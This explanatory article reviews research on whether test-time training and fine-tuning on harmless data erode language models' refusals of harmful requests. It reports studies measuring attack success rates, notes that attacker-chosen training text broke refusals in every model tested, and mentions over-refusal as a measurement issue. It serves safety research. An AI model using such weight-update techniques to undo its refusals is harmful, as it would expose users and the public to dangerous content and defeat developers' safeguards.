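# Does test-time training on harmless data weaken a language model's safety training?

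## What is test-time training, and what does safety training put into a model?

Test-time training (TTT) is a family of methods that update a model's weights when it is used. Before a language model answers a query, the system trains it for a few steps on material drawn from that query, and the updated model then writes the answer. Developers usually freeze a language model's weights after training and serve the same copy to everyone. TTT comes from computer vision, where researchers proposed it around 2020 for test images that looked unlike the training images. It has since raised language models' scores on puzzles, mathematics and long-document tasks.

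TTT changes weights that also store what the model learned in safety training, the stage of development that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken those refusals, so in 2026 researchers began to measure whether TTT's brief updates on harmless data do the same when nobody intends harm.

### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. A large language model has billions of weights, usually written together as θ. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, a model learns when it updates its weights.

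Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, which is a measure of the model's error. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01.

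The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, records for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves each weight the opposite way, by an amount that the learning rate η scales:

θ' = θ − η∇L(θ)

A model with a single weight θ illustrates the update. If the loss is (θ − 3)² and θ starts at 1, the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the weight moves to 1.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. With η = 1.5, the weight jumps to 7 and the loss rises to 16, so too large a learning rate can make the model worse even on the data the step was meant to fit. The loss L is also the only objective in the formula, so if L does not measure refusals, no term in the step protects them.

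Changing all the weights of a large model for each query takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this memory use by freezing each original weight matrix W and training two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. The model then computes with W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million entries, a LoRA of rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many. Deleting BA restores the original model exactly, which suits a temporary update. The change in behaviour may still be large, because adding BA can alter every entry of the matrix. Ekin Akyürek, who led the best-known TTT experiment on language models, said in MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning* that training very few parameters can improve accuracy a great deal.

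### One cycle, from query to reset

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general procedure, which later work on language models largely follows.

1. The system starts from the original weights θ.
2. It builds a small temporary training set D out of the query.
3. It takes k gradient steps on D. With k = 1 this is the formula above; with more steps, each one starts from the weights that the last one left.
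4. The model answers the query with the updated weights θ'.
5. The system throws the update away and returns to θ, or else keeps θ' for the next query.

*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes resetting the model after each answer as standard practice, so any damage lasts for only one answer. Some systems keep the update, so damage could in principle build up. TTT is slow in both cases. MIT reported that a model that normally answers in under a minute might need five or ten minutes with TTT.

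Some researchers also use "test-time training" for architectures whose internal memory consists of weights that the model rewrites as it reads ("fast weights"). The two meanings overlap, since *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats a subset of an existing model's parameters as fast weights. Antonelli's group studied explicit gradient steps on ordinary released models, which is the case where the safety question is easiest to state.

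### Where the training signal comes from

A query comes without its correct answer, so the system has to train on what it has. The simplest option is the query's own text. For example, if each word in the prompt "List three rivers in France" is one token and the model gives the last four words probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.04, their product is 0.0001 and the loss is 9.2. After a gradient step, the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, with a product of 0.001 and a loss of 6.9. The model is now better at predicting the question, but it hasn't seen any answer, good or bad.

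Test-time training looks pointless for a five-word prompt, and the case for it rests on long inputs. In NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* (2026), Yu Sun and Yejin Choi observe that next-token training compresses a huge amount of text into a model's weights. They propose continuing this training at test time on the document in front of the model, so that the weights store what matters in it. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) describe a variant that takes its training target from the model's own internal state at the next position. On RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks, this variant raised the average score by 3.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.9 points for Qwen3-0.6B.

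Akyürek's group had more to train on, because their tasks came with solved examples. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles on small coloured grids. Each puzzle demonstrates a hidden rule with two to seven pairs of input and output grids, then asks for the output of a new input. Suppose the rule is "swap the left and right columns" and the puzzle has three demonstrations, P, Q and R. The system hides P's output, shows Q and R as examples, and trains the model to produce the hidden output. Doing the same with Q and R makes three leave-one-out tasks, and showing the two visible examples in either order makes six. The system also trains on transformed copies of these tasks. The column-swapping rule still holds if every grid is rotated by a half turn, or if every red cell becomes blue. Each task therefore has four versions (original, rotated, recoloured, and both rotated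 and recoloured), so the three demonstrations produce 24 training tasks with known answers.

Akyürek and colleagues capped the training set at 250 examples per puzzle and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each puzzle. On 80 ARC puzzles, this raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on synthetic puzzles, from 5% to 29%. Most of the gain depended on how they built the data. The model solved 16 fewer puzzles without the transformed copies and 11 fewer without the leave-one-out format. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 53.0% on the full public validation set. These puzzles are about as harmless as training data can be, so the method is a natural test case for accidental damage to safety training.

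When there are no solved examples, a system can train a model on its own answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, named their version test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers a question many times, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. Samples that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. For example, if eight samples for 17 × 6 give 102 five times, 112 twice and 96 once, the five samples ending in 102 get the reward. The average reward is 0.625, so those five are 0.375 above the average and the other three are 0.625 below it. The update therefore makes the five more likely and the three less likely.

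The arithmetic would be the same if five samples had given 112. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes that failure, in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and its share of the vote grows from round to round. In November, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stated that the field still had no formal account of when labels a model generates for itself are reliable. Even so, Zuo and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, though the same model lost 1.4 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

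TTRL fits the definition of TTT only loosely. Zuo's group drew 64 samples per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. They went through a whole benchmark of unlabelled questions up to 80 times before scoring the model, so the weights used to answer each question had also been trained on all the others. This differs greatly from taking one or two steps on a single prompt and then resetting the weights, and a safety result for one procedure may not hold for the other.

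### Who uses it in 2026

Most users of test-time training are researchers, and they mostly apply it to hard problems where an answer is worth waiting for. The clearest example is TTT-Discover, from *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), which trains OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on one research problem at a time, using a numerical score for each attempt. It set new records on Erdős' minimum overlap problem in mathematics and in a competition for fast GPU code, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. *Agentic-TTT* (October 2026) discusses TTT-Discover alongside AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, and considers how to decide, in a mixed stream of queries, when to adapt the model and when to answer with the frozen one. For everyday use, Feng and colleagues list persistent barriers, including heavy computation and a poor fit with existing architectures.

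Antonelli and colleagues stated in May 2026 that no provider offered a dedicated interface for TTT. Researchers instead use general fine-tuning services, above all Tinker, which rents out LoRA training by the step and was also used for the TTT-Discover experiments. Tinker is still on sale. In November, The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reported that its owner was releasing a new model there first. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* lets companies write their own training loops for open models, and a start-up called Trajectory retrains its customers' models on feedback from users, according to UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round*. These companies sell the training of a model that the customer then keeps, so a customer who wants an update for each query has to build that part.

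### What safety training leaves in the weights

After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model continues whatever text it is given and has no settled habit of refusing requests. Developers add that habit afterwards, and Antonelli and colleagues name three common procedures for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human judgement of harmfulness with an AI's judgement based on a written list of principles. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses.

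Suppose someone asks for help forging a prescription, and the model drafts two replies, one that gives instructions and one that declines and suggests seeing a doctor. The raters prefer the refusal, so a gradient step makes the refusal more probable and the instructions less probable. After many such comparisons on many subjects, the model begins its reply to most harmful requests with a refusal.

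Safety training shifts a model's probabilities rather than adding an explicit rule to the network. Antonelli and colleagues express the chance of harm for a given prompt as the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful continuations. Safety training makes this sum small but seldom zero, and any later change to the weights can raise or lower it. In a frozen model the sum stays fixed because, as Transformer explains, developers do this tuning before release and nothing a user types in a chat alters the weights. TTT removes that guarantee because it updates the weights while the model is in use.

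The model also has to refuse selectively. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe the aim as conditional behaviour, meaning that the model should refuse harmful requests and complete benign ones. Refusing a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process, is called over-refusal. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on a test of only harmful requests, so a safety score means little unless the model is also tested on harmless ones.

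Benign data here means training data that contains no harmful answers and isn't intended to weaken safety. Grid puzzles and mathematics problems clearly qualify. A harmful request is a borderline case that matters for TTT in particular, because a system that trains on the user's prompt would train on the request itself. The request meets the definition, since it contains no harmful answer and nobody has tampered with it, but unlike a grid puzzle, it asks for something harmful.

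### Counting harmful answers

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of responses to harmful test requests that a judge, normally another language model, rates as harmful compliance. The term comes from research on attacks but is also used where there is no attacker. Antonelli and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 50 harmful requests. They counted a response only if a further check found it to be a real answer, since an overtrained model can produce gibberish that a judge mistakes for compliance. Khattar and colleagues used prompts that other people had written to get past refusals. Their results show how much ASR depends on the choice of prompts. Before any test-time training, their Llama model with 8 billion parameters had an ASR of 1% on one collection and 90% on another, whose prompts other researchers had tuned against that model. ASRs from different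 studies therefore aren't directly comparable, and it is safer to look at the change in ASR before and after the update within a single study.

ASR@10, a stricter measure, is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of ten sampled responses is harmful. It suits situations where a user can press "regenerate". Even a small chance of a harmful response per sample can produce a much higher ASR@10. If each response has a 2% chance of being harmful and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is harmful is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. At 4% per response, it is about 34%.

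Real requests are not all alike, so the same ASR can correspond to very different values of ASR@10. If a test samples ten responses to each of 50 requests and ten of the 500 responses are harmful, the ASR is 2%. ASR@10 is 20% if those ten responses answer ten different requests, but only 2% if they all answer the same one. In a test of that size, a single request changes ASR@10 by two percentage points, so a shift from 2% to 4% may be due to chance alone.

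## Does ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weaken refusals?

Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Depending on the model and the examples, the effect ranges from no measurable change to a near-collapse in refusals. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a task or style and keeping the new weights. It uses the same kind of gradient step as test-time training, and researchers have measured its effect on refusals since 2023. All the results in this section come from fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about test-time training.

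A fine-tuning example usually pairs a request with a target answer, and the loss counts only the answer's tokens.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's interface. Much of the paper concerns deliberate attacks, but one set of experiments covers fine-tuning by customers who mean no harm.

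For that customer's data, they used three popular collections. Alpaca contains general instructions with answers from an earlier OpenAI model, and Dolly contains similar instructions with answers written by people. LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images, and they used it only on Llama-2, after connecting the model to an image encoder. They trained all of Llama-2's weights for one pass through the data (one "epoch"), with the officially recommended settings and batches of 128 examples. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch, and the number of epochs was the only setting OpenAI's interface let them choose.

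The test used 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share rated 5. This is a strict version of ASR, since a 4 doesn't count. The group kept the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) the same before and after training, so a change in instructions can't explain the results.

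| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Refusals weakened in all five cases. After Llama-2 was trained on Alpaca, the number of responses with the worst rating rose from 1 to 53 out of 330. That is a large increase for a model whose developer had put a lot of work into safety, though the model was still far from answering everything. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than the other categories, so a test covering only a few kinds of harm could miss much of the effect or exaggerate it.

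### Which examples do the damage

Alpaca and Dolly contain thousands of very different examples, so an average over each dataset doesn't show whether every example weakens refusals a little or a few cause most of the effect. In *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found that after training on just 100 selected harmless examples, a model complied with more than 70% of the harmful test requests. With 100 examples chosen at random, it complied with 13%, according to a later summary by Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) in *Follow the Gradient*.

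The selected examples were often lists, bullet points or maths questions, none of which looks dangerous to a person or to a filter that searches for toxic text. The maths questions are relevant here because mathematics is also one of the main uses of test-time training. The group assessed two sizes of Llama-2 chat model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 chat model and Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct, according to another version of the paper, *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024).

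A comparison of 100 selected examples with 100 random ones describes only one end of the range. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tried to rank every example in a collection by how much it would weaken safety. They then drew five sets of 1,000 examples from different points in the ranking and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. If the ranking is right, ASR should fall steadily from the riskiest set to the safest. With the better of their two scoring variants, the results on Dolly were:

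| Model | Riskiest set | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

For each model, the five training sets came from the same harmless collection and had the same size, and the training was the same. Even so, a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on one set complied with most harmful requests, while a copy trained on another complied with almost none. Scores computed with Qwen3-8B also correctly ranked the five sets by attack success rate (ASR) for Qwen3-32B, where ASR ranged from 28.9% down to 2.0%. This suggests that part of the risk comes from the examples themselves rather than from a quirk of one model.

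However, findings differ on which examples are risky. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested two versions of the ranking by He and colleagues, which ordered the sets correctly in only one of twelve trials. On Qwen3-8B, the Dolly set that one version ranked riskiest gave an ASR of 3.5%, the lowest of that version's five sets. Harmless examples do seem to differ enormously in their effect, since two groups found this using different methods. A short list of dangerous formats is much less reliable, because a maths question that weakened Llama-2's refusals may not affect another model.

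Reddy's group tested the idea on Tulu 3, an open dataset as large as those developers use for post-training. They scored all 939,343 examples and removed the 20% whose effect on the weights most resembled that of unsafe responses. The removed text included records of failed tool calls, arithmetic word problems and plain coding tasks. Training models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families on the remaining examples lowered an automated attack's success rate by up to 22%. The group measured this gain under attack, so we can't infer from it how much more often the models would refuse a plainly worded harmful request.

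Variation between examples could make test-time training either riskier or safer than fine-tuning on a large mixed collection. A system that builds its training set from a single query gets very similar examples, such as all grid puzzles or all maths questions. A mixed collection averages risky and safe examples together, but a uniform set may consist almost entirely of one or the other. An average result for Alpaca is therefore a poor predictor of how training on any particular query will affect refusals.

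### Newer models

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 are now very old, and some recent results suggest that better safety training has since solved the problem. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned the chat versions of four Llama and Qwen models on general instructions, school maths, science questions and reading comprehension. They used LoRA for five epochs and tested every checkpoint on 1,840 unsafe requests. On the four tasks with checkable answers, harmfulness generally rose during the first two epochs and then fell. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as when they started, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, which had started out fairly unsafe, had become safer. Only the smallest model, a Llama with 1 billion parameters, became more harmful on average.

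*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found little damage. It mainly studies deliberately altered training data, but includes ordinary Alpaca examples as a control. It scores the harmfulness of responses to AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5. After 300 steps on 1,000 Alpaca examples, the average score was 1.04 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, 1.13 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 1.00 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen. In a smaller run on 100 unaltered examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 1.00, against 1.01 before any fine-tuning. Scores on two other sets of requests were somewhat higher, up to 1.69, though the authors considered them close to where the models had started.

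Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly. They found a reference to a safety evaluation in the fine-tuning job's log and suspected that OpenAI had added protections during or after training, so the result is weak evidence about what the gradient steps did.

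In *Unforgotten Safety*, by contrast, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) found what looks like a large effect. They fine-tuned a safety-trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on three harmless tasks, for three epochs each. The attack success rate (ASR) afterwards was 66.0% for GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, 46.4% for writing Python code, and only 6.2% for SST2, where the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The effect clearly depends on the task, and maths again weakened safety the most.

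Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used GSM8K as one of their tasks, and their 8-billion-parameter models suffered no lasting harm. The results likely differ because the models began with different amounts of safety training. Alssum and colleagues started with a Llama-2 model that had no safety training and taught it to refuse with 10,000 examples of their own, half of which paired harmful requests with refusals. Meta's chat models had much more extensive safety training, and lighter training may be easier to undo. This explanation is a guess, because the two groups also used different test requests and settings.

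Good safety training by the developer isn't a complete answer either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which both had such training, and the riskiest datasets still pushed the attack success rate above 70%. Those runs lasted ten epochs, at a learning rate chosen to make the damage easier to see. At a learning rate ten times lower, with 5,000 examples from Dolly or Alpaca, the average safety of responses still declined in all three of the models they tested. The newer evidence therefore suggests that the risk has persisted since 2023, and that it is now avoidable for current models under ordinary settings but returns with long training or an unlucky choice of data.

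### How much of the difference is noise?

Many of these comparisons use only one training run per condition, which Fraser and colleagues showed is risky. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, and repeated every run five times with a different random seed. The seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples, so a result that depends on it is partly due to chance.

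Harmfulness rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset, which supports the basic finding, but the size of the rise was much less consistent. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four epochs on Dolly fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the random seed. That is a difference of about 40 answers on a test of 440 requests.

Testing the same fine-tuned model twice also gave different scores when the model sampled its responses with some randomness. For one hateful request about foreign students, a model rebuked the user in one sample and produced xenophobic abuse in another. Scores generally varied more from test to test for the fine-tuned models than for the originals, so the measurement is less reliable for the models researchers need to assess.

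The authors describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but they link to the base versions, which Meta and Mistral released without the chat training that their "Instruct" versions have. If the experiment used those versions, the models had few trained refusals to lose. The seed-to-seed variation would still be real, but the rise in harmfulness would be weaker evidence about safety-trained models.

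The judge is another source of error. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice questions, it sometimes began to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous advice. These answers were harmless, but Llama Guard, the Meta model the group used to classify responses, marked many of them as unsafe. The automatic score therefore made damage to the model's ability to answer look like a loss of safety. The group also compared Llama Guard with a second judge, which checks only whether the model fulfilled the request, and the two didn't agree well on how safety changed during training.

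A shift of a few percentage points after a single run is therefore weak evidence in either direction. The rise in Llama-2's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 16.1% is stronger evidence, especially because four other comparisons moved in the same direction. Single-run measurements of TTT will also need caution, because the expected changes are smaller and variation between seeds could easily hide or imitate them.

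### How test-time training differs

The most obvious difference between these fine-tuning runs and TTT is the number of gradient steps. Qi and colleagues' version of Dolly has 14,624 examples by Fraser's count, so one epoch in batches of 128 takes about 114 steps. Alssum's group took 3,000 steps on GSM8K, and the control run by Wang, Hu and colleagues took 300. A TTT system may take one step or a handful. If each step does a similar small amount of damage, a handful should do very little.

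Damage may not grow so evenly. Vishnubhotla's group saw harmfulness rise early and then fall, but they first measured it after a full pass through the data, so they didn't examine the first few steps. Qi and colleagues found that five steps on openly harmful data removed many of Llama-2's refusals. Harmless data should have a much weaker effect, but their result shows that five steps aren't always too few to matter.

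Fine-tuning also tends to use more data, typically thousands of examples, while TTT may use a single prompt. Some TTT methods use more than that. Akyürek's group built up to 250 training examples for each puzzle, more than the 100 that He and colleagues needed. But the puzzle examples were variations on a few demonstrations, so they were far less varied than 250 separate questions and answers would be.

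Where the answers come from may matter more than either number. The answers in Alpaca and Dolly come from outside the model, so fine-tuning on them trains the model to respond the way someone else does. TTT on a plain prompt has no answer to imitate, and its loss includes the words of the question, which the fine-tuning loss leaves out. TTT on solved puzzles is closer to fine-tuning because the demonstrations contain correct outputs. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself.

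Fraser's group kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones generated by Llama-3.2-1B, then fine-tuned the same model on them. The model was much less harmful than after training on the original answers. With Dolly's questions, it was slightly safer after one epoch than before training, but slightly less safe by the end. A model's own answers are already probable under its weights, so training on them changes the model less. This result is encouraging for TTT on self-generated text, although the doubt about the starting model applies here too, and TTRL adds a reward that this experiment didn't have.

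Finally, a fine-tuned model answers every later request with its updated weights, and researchers test it with harmful requests unrelated to its training data. A TTT system that resets uses the weights it updated on a grid puzzle only to solve that puzzle, so any weakening of its refusals would not affect how it answers harmful requests. The weakening could matter if the operator keeps the update, if a single query mixes harmless examples with a harmful request, or if the model trains on the harmful request itself.

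## Do refusals weaken when a model trains on the prompt or on augmented examples?

Refusals can weaken when a model trains on the prompt, at least if the prompt is a harmful request. In May 2026, Antonelli and colleagues found that after only one or two gradient steps, several small models complied with harmful requests they had previously refused, while the two largest models hardly changed on the main test. Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for harmless text followed by a harmful request, or for augmented examples such as rotated grid puzzles, so the evidence on those cases is indirect.

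### Training on the harmful request

The group tested seven open-weight chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The main test set contained 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. For each request, the group trained the model for 1, 2, 5 or 10 steps to predict the request's words, then gave it the same request and sampled ten responses. The training text contained no answer and no rewording meant to get past the model's refusals. The group restored the original weights before the next request.

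Average ASR@10 under LoRA rose from 4% to 17%, which the group's project page lists as a gain of 13 percentage points. The full results for ASR@10 under LoRA were:

| Model | Before | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 16% | 4% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Llama3 8B | 2% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
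| Gemma 7B | 10% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama3 70B | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Average of the seven | 4.0% | 12.9% | 9.7% | 7.4% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is an average of each of the seven models' most harmful result, whichever step count produced it. Qwen2.5 7B's came after one step, Llama3 8B's after two and Llama3 70B's after ten. The bottom row instead averages each column, and its highest value is 12.9%.

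Picking the highest of several scores can make an effect appear where there isn't one. Suppose training did nothing, and each request always had a 4% chance of producing at least one harmful response in ten responses. If four separate tests each used 50 requests, their scores would vary by chance, and the highest would average about 7%. Selection could therefore account for roughly 3 of the 13 points, but not all of them, since the average after one step is still about three times the starting value.

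The averages at a fixed step count are also closer to what a company running TTT would see, because it would choose a number of steps that improved the model's answers, without knowing which choice produced the most harm. The 17% figure is better read as a rough worst case over the settings the group tried. Even the fixed-step averages come from unusual settings, because the group had tuned the learning rates to make a deliberate attack work. Every model's LoRA learning rate was also lower at ten steps than at one, which may partly explain the decline.

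The group also trained the five smaller models with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. Average ASR@10 rose from 4.4% to 15.6% after one step, then fell to 12.0%, 8.8% and 8.0% after two, five and ten steps. Full fine-tuning and LoRA gave similar results, so the damage isn't specific to LoRA.

### Which models, and which requests

Qwen2.5 7B had the largest rise, from 1 of 50 requests to 19 (38%) with LoRA. Chance can't plausibly explain a change that large, and full fine-tuning produced almost the same result (36%). Llama3 8B also peaked at similar rates under both methods, 22% with LoRA and 24% with full fine-tuning.

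Elsewhere the effect was small or absent. Gemma's ASR@10 under LoRA was below its starting value at every step count. With training on the request alone, ASR@10 rose in 16 of the table's 28 combinations of model and step count, stayed the same in 4 and fell in 8. These results don't fit the claim in the workshop abstract that preceded the paper, *Test-Time Training Undermines Existing Safety Guardrails*, that TTT "consistently improves" the attack success rate.

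The two largest models were the most resistant, but this doesn't establish that size protects a model. The group adapted these models' settings from the smaller models instead of tuning them, and two models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of better safety training. When an attacker chose the training text, ASR@10 rose above 75% in every model, so brief updates can overcome even the largest models' refusals.

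Even in the models that changed most, harmful responses were concentrated in a minority of requests. After one LoRA step, Qwen2.5 7B gave 89 harmful responses out of 500 (ten for each of 50 requests), compared with 4 before training. Only 19 of the requests (38%) produced any harmful responses, and those 19 averaged nearly five out of ten. If every response had had the same 17.8% chance of being harmful, about 86% of the requests would have produced at least one.

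Since the system makes a separate update for each request, this may be because some requests were close to the edge of what the model would refuse, or because some updates happened to change the weights in a way that weakened refusals. Repeating the training on each request with several random seeds would help tell these apart, but the published tables don't include the spread across repeated runs.

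The group also tried the procedure on Tinker, a commercial training service, with Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Both models had an ASR@10 of 0% after five and ten steps. This is only limited reassurance, because Qwen3 8B had also hardly changed after five and ten steps on the group's own machines, where its ASR@10 was 2%. It had risen to 16% there after a single step. For fewer than five steps on Tinker, the paper has no table of results, only a general statement that the attacks were unsuccessful. Tinker also offers fewer LoRA settings, so the two sets of runs weren't identical.

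### Two other sets of harmful requests

Fifty requests is a small test, so the group repeated the experiment on two other collections. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, such as malware and physical harm. Some of the requests come from AdvBench, so JailbreakBench isn't a fully independent check. The other collection, from the AI research organisation Transluce, has 48 requests for dangerous technical knowledge about illegal drugs, explosives, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

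The table shows average ASR@10 for the seven models under LoRA. The last column uses the group's method of taking each model's highest score.

| Test set | Before | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | Highest per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench selection | 4.0% | 12.9% | 9.7% | 7.4% | 5.7% | 17.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 4.7% | 19.6% | 14.7% | 9.7% | 8.6% | 23.3% |
| Transluce | 30.4% | 46.4% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 26.2% | 52.1% |

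The JailbreakBench results largely match those of the first test. The same four models (both Qwen2.5 models, Qwen3 8B and Llama3 8B) had the largest rises, and the two largest models again stayed within about a point of their starting values.

The Transluce averages are harder to interpret because the two Qwen2.5 models already had an ASR@10 of 83% and 90% before training, which left little room to rise. After five or ten steps, the average across all seven models was lower than before training. The last column doesn't show this drop because it uses only the highest scores, which still rose by more than 20 points.

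Some models nevertheless changed greatly on this set. Qwen3 8B went from 18.8% to 85.4% after one LoRA step, then fell to 0% at five steps. Gemma, which had seemed almost unaffected by LoRA, went from 3 of the 48 requests to 36 after one step of full fine-tuning. Qwen3 32B had seemed unaffected on the other two sets but went from 5 requests to 12 after five steps on this one, so its apparent resistance may depend on the requests. Llama3 70B never rose above its starting value of 1 request.

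### When broken text looks harmful

A model that trains repeatedly on one sentence can overfit, learning the sentence so thoroughly that it stops writing normal text. If its response begins "Sure, here is a guide to" and then repeats that phrase for a page, it can mislead the automatic judge because it resembles an answer, even though it contains nothing dangerous.

To gauge how serious the problem was, the group collected 50 broken outputs from their TTT experiments. Some restated the task and stopped, others looped or turned into gibberish, and a few were unfilled templates. The judge, Llama3 70B, rated all 50 as harmful. Adding them to 300 responses that people had already labelled lowered the judge's accuracy from 91% to 78%.

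This result shows that the judge can't detect this kind of failure, but the 50 examples can't be used to estimate how often TTT causes it, because the group assembled them to test the judge.

The group tried two remedies. Simple rules that flagged repetition, copied prompts and a very small vocabulary caught 45 of the 50, missing five neatly formatted templates. The group also asked a second language model only whether each response was a real answer, and it caught all 50. At first it also rejected some genuine answers because the benchmark had cut them off at 150 tokens, but a revised prompt fixed this and brought overall accuracy to 92.3%. The group applied this validity check to all the attack success rates above.

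The check makes the increases more trustworthy, because a model can't score as harmful by writing nonsense. But it also makes low scores harder to interpret, because a broken response counts as safe, just as a refusal does, and the paper doesn't report how many responses failed the check in each condition. When ASR@10 drops from 16% after one step to 2% after five, the model may have gone back to refusing, or it may have lost some of its ability to answer any prompt.

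The check also can't correct the judge's ordinary mistakes. The judge rated 21 of the 300 labelled responses as harmful when people had labelled them safe. Such errors add to the chance variation that already makes small differences in the tables hard to interpret.

### What happened to harmless requests

If training on a request simply made the model more willing to answer, the model should refuse fewer harmless requests as it complies with more harmful ones. Antonelli's group tested this with JailbreakBench, which pairs its 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same subjects. They trained the models on the harmless requests in the same way and counted how often the models refused.

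Before LoRA training, the seven models refused an average of 14.6% of the time. This fell to 13.7% after one step and 9.7% after two, then rose to 11.1% after five and 11.9% after ten. The group interprets this to mean that the models became more compliant overall and no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

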